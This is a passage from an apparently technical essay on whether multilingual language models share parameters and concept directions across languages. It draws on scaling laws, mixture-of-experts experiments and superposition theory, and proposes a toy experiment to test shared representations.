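Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments.

With an exponent of 0.11, doubling the number of languages raises the part of the loss due to limited model size by about 8% (2^0.11 ≈ 1.08). The number of parameters, N, must rise by more than 8% to compensate, because its exponent is below 1. Longpre and colleagues calculate that four times as many languages require 1.4 times as many parameters, so each doubling requires about 18% more (√1.4 ≈ 1.18).

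The exponent of −0.04 means that each language needs less data when there are more languages. When the number of languages quadruples, the total data must grow by a factor of 2.74, so the data per language falls by 32%, or about 17% for each doubling. Training on one language therefore helps the model learn others, which supports the idea that this transfer is why models share representations.

At 18% per doubling, fifty languages would need about 2.6 times as many parameters as one. If each language had its own model, the fifty languages together would need 50 times as many, and the formula's exponent for the number of languages would be about 0.45 instead of 0.11. These results make it very unlikely that languages have entirely separate parameters.

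But languages could still have separate directions, because directions take up little room. In the example with 100,000 concepts, 20 of them active at a time, a model of one language would need about 170 dimensions, compared with 249 for the separate code and 178 for the shared code. If depth stays the same, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width:

| Arrangement for fifty languages | Parameters, relative to one language |
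|---|---|
| Fifty separate models | 50 |
| Fitted by Longpre and colleagues | 2.6 |
| Separate directions in one model (calculated from width alone) | 2.1 |
| Shared directions in one model (calculated from width alone) | 1.1 |

The last two rows count only the width needed to store the directions, not the parameters that compute with them or store each language's words and grammar. If a separate code also had to repeat every computation in all fifty languages, the lower bound on parameters would rise about 67-fold, which is hard to reconcile with the fitted figure. A model could avoid most of this increase by, for example, sharing grammatical operations while keeping separate directions for many concepts. If each added language needs few extra parameters, that is therefore good evidence that languages share parameters, but it does not show that they share concept directions.

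Longpre and colleagues also measured how much training on a second language helps or harms the first, with zero meaning no net effect. The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts, so most pairs interfered with each other, though less when they shared a script. The scores improved as models grew. This could mean that larger models share more between languages, or only that the languages compete less for capacity.

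### Making room without removing shared layers

Mixture-of-experts models make it possible to add parameters while keeping the amount of computation per token almost the same. Each layer contains several versions of the MLP, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models with up to 32 experts, using one expert per token. They measured how much the loss on the same 12 languages rose when the training data covered 200 languages instead of 12, with the same number of tokens for each of the original languages:

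| Experts per layer | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

Using 32 experts instead of one therefore reduced the penalty from adding languages by 83%. When Dag and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds at one model size, the reductions were 84%, 83% and 66%. These results are good evidence that much of the penalty comes from a shortage of parameters.

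The experiment does not measure whether the models with fewer experts shared more. Experts could help by giving languages separate parameters, or by giving every language more shared parameters. Dag and colleagues cite Bandarkar and colleagues (2026), who found that mixture-of-experts models tend to specialise by language in the early and late layers but share experts across languages in the middle ones. These models could send each language to different experts in the middle layers too, so it is less likely that they share there only for lack of capacity.

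Sharing also seems to help before capacity runs out. In the largest models in the main comparison, training on 200 languages at first gave a lower loss on the original 12 than training on those 12 alone. Training on 200 became worse only later, and having 32 experts delayed this change until the models had used about 2.7 times as much computation. Early in training, when a model has seen little text in each language, what it learns from one language can help with another. Competition for parameters seems to matter more later.

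Dimensions are less likely to be the bottleneck. Bafna and colleagues proved that an aligned embedding space needs only about log L extra dimensions for L languages, and their experiments suggest that data matters more than dimensions. They trained small BERT-type models on up to 100 languages without increasing the number of dimensions. They varied whether the total amount of text was fixed, whether languages had equal amounts of it, and whether they evaluated all the languages or only the first ten.

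This gave eight combinations. In four, as the number of languages grew, the languages became less aligned and the relations between concepts within each language became less accurate. In the other four, at least one of these measures stayed stable or improved. Those were generally the combinations in which the evaluated languages kept a lot of text. For example, when the ten original languages kept all their text, their embeddings stayed roughly as good even as the total rose to 100 languages.

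So adding languages does not reliably increase or reduce alignment, whereas the scarcity explanation predicts an increase. Kesen and colleagues saw alignment fall even though each language kept the same amount of text, while alignment among the ten languages in this example stayed roughly stable. The two studies used different kinds of input and different languages, so we cannot tell which of these explains the different results.

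### Loss, width and superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that larger language models have a lower loss partly because their greater width reduces interference between features. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more common than others. By changing the penalty on large weights, they could make the network represent only the most common features or nearly all of them.

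When the network represents only the common features, most of the loss comes from the features it leaves out, so how quickly the loss falls with width depends on how common those features are. For example, if the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%.

When the network represents nearly all the features, most of the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. The typical squared overlap in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width roughly halves it. This relationship held for many distributions of feature frequency. Liu and colleagues found a similar relationship in four families of open language models, with a fitted exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1.

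Their explanation also fits the scaling law of Longpre and colleagues reasonably well. If depth is fixed, the parameter count N grows with the square of the width m, so a loss proportional to 1/m falls as N^−0.5. If depth grows in proportion to width, the loss falls as N^−0.33. Longpre and colleagues' results for quadrupling the number of languages imply an exponent of about −0.45, which lies between the two. But other scaling theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size, so the fit does not prove that superposition is the cause.

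The exponent is also a weak test of whether languages share directions. Sharing reduces the number of directions, but this barely reduces the overlap between them, so the exponent should be close to 1 with or without sharing.

Extending the theory to languages would require artificial data in which a network can choose between the two codes. The features could be pairs such as dog-in-English and dog-in-Korean. Suppose the network represents dog-in-English as the sum of a "dog" direction and an "English" direction, where all the concept and language directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If only dog-in-English is active, the dot products and final readings are:

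| Feature being read | Dot product | After a bias of −1 and a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog-in-English | 2 | 1 |
| Dog-in-Korean | 1 | 0 |
| Cat-in-English | 1 | 0 |
| Cat-in-Korean | 0 | 0 |

The network can decode every pair correctly with only C + L dimensions for C × L pairs. A shared code can therefore be a form of superposition in which the directions for pairs overlap systematically. But it saves no space if only one pair is ever active, so the experiment should include inputs with several concepts in the same language.

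Researchers could train such networks at several widths and check whether the difference between English and Korean is the same for every concept. If a shortage of dimensions causes sharing, the differences should become more alike as the network gets narrower. Researchers could also vary the penalty on large weights to see whether any change depends on width itself or on the amount of superposition.

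The main reason to expect limited capacity to cause sharing is that repeating a computation for each language uses capacity. A network that only reconstructs its input would not test this, so the task should also require the network to infer something in every language, such as "guide dog" from "dog" and "blindness". The equivalent experiment in language models would train models of several sizes on the same multilingual text and compare them at equal loss in each language. Removing or swapping concept directions would then show whether the smaller models rely more on shared directions.
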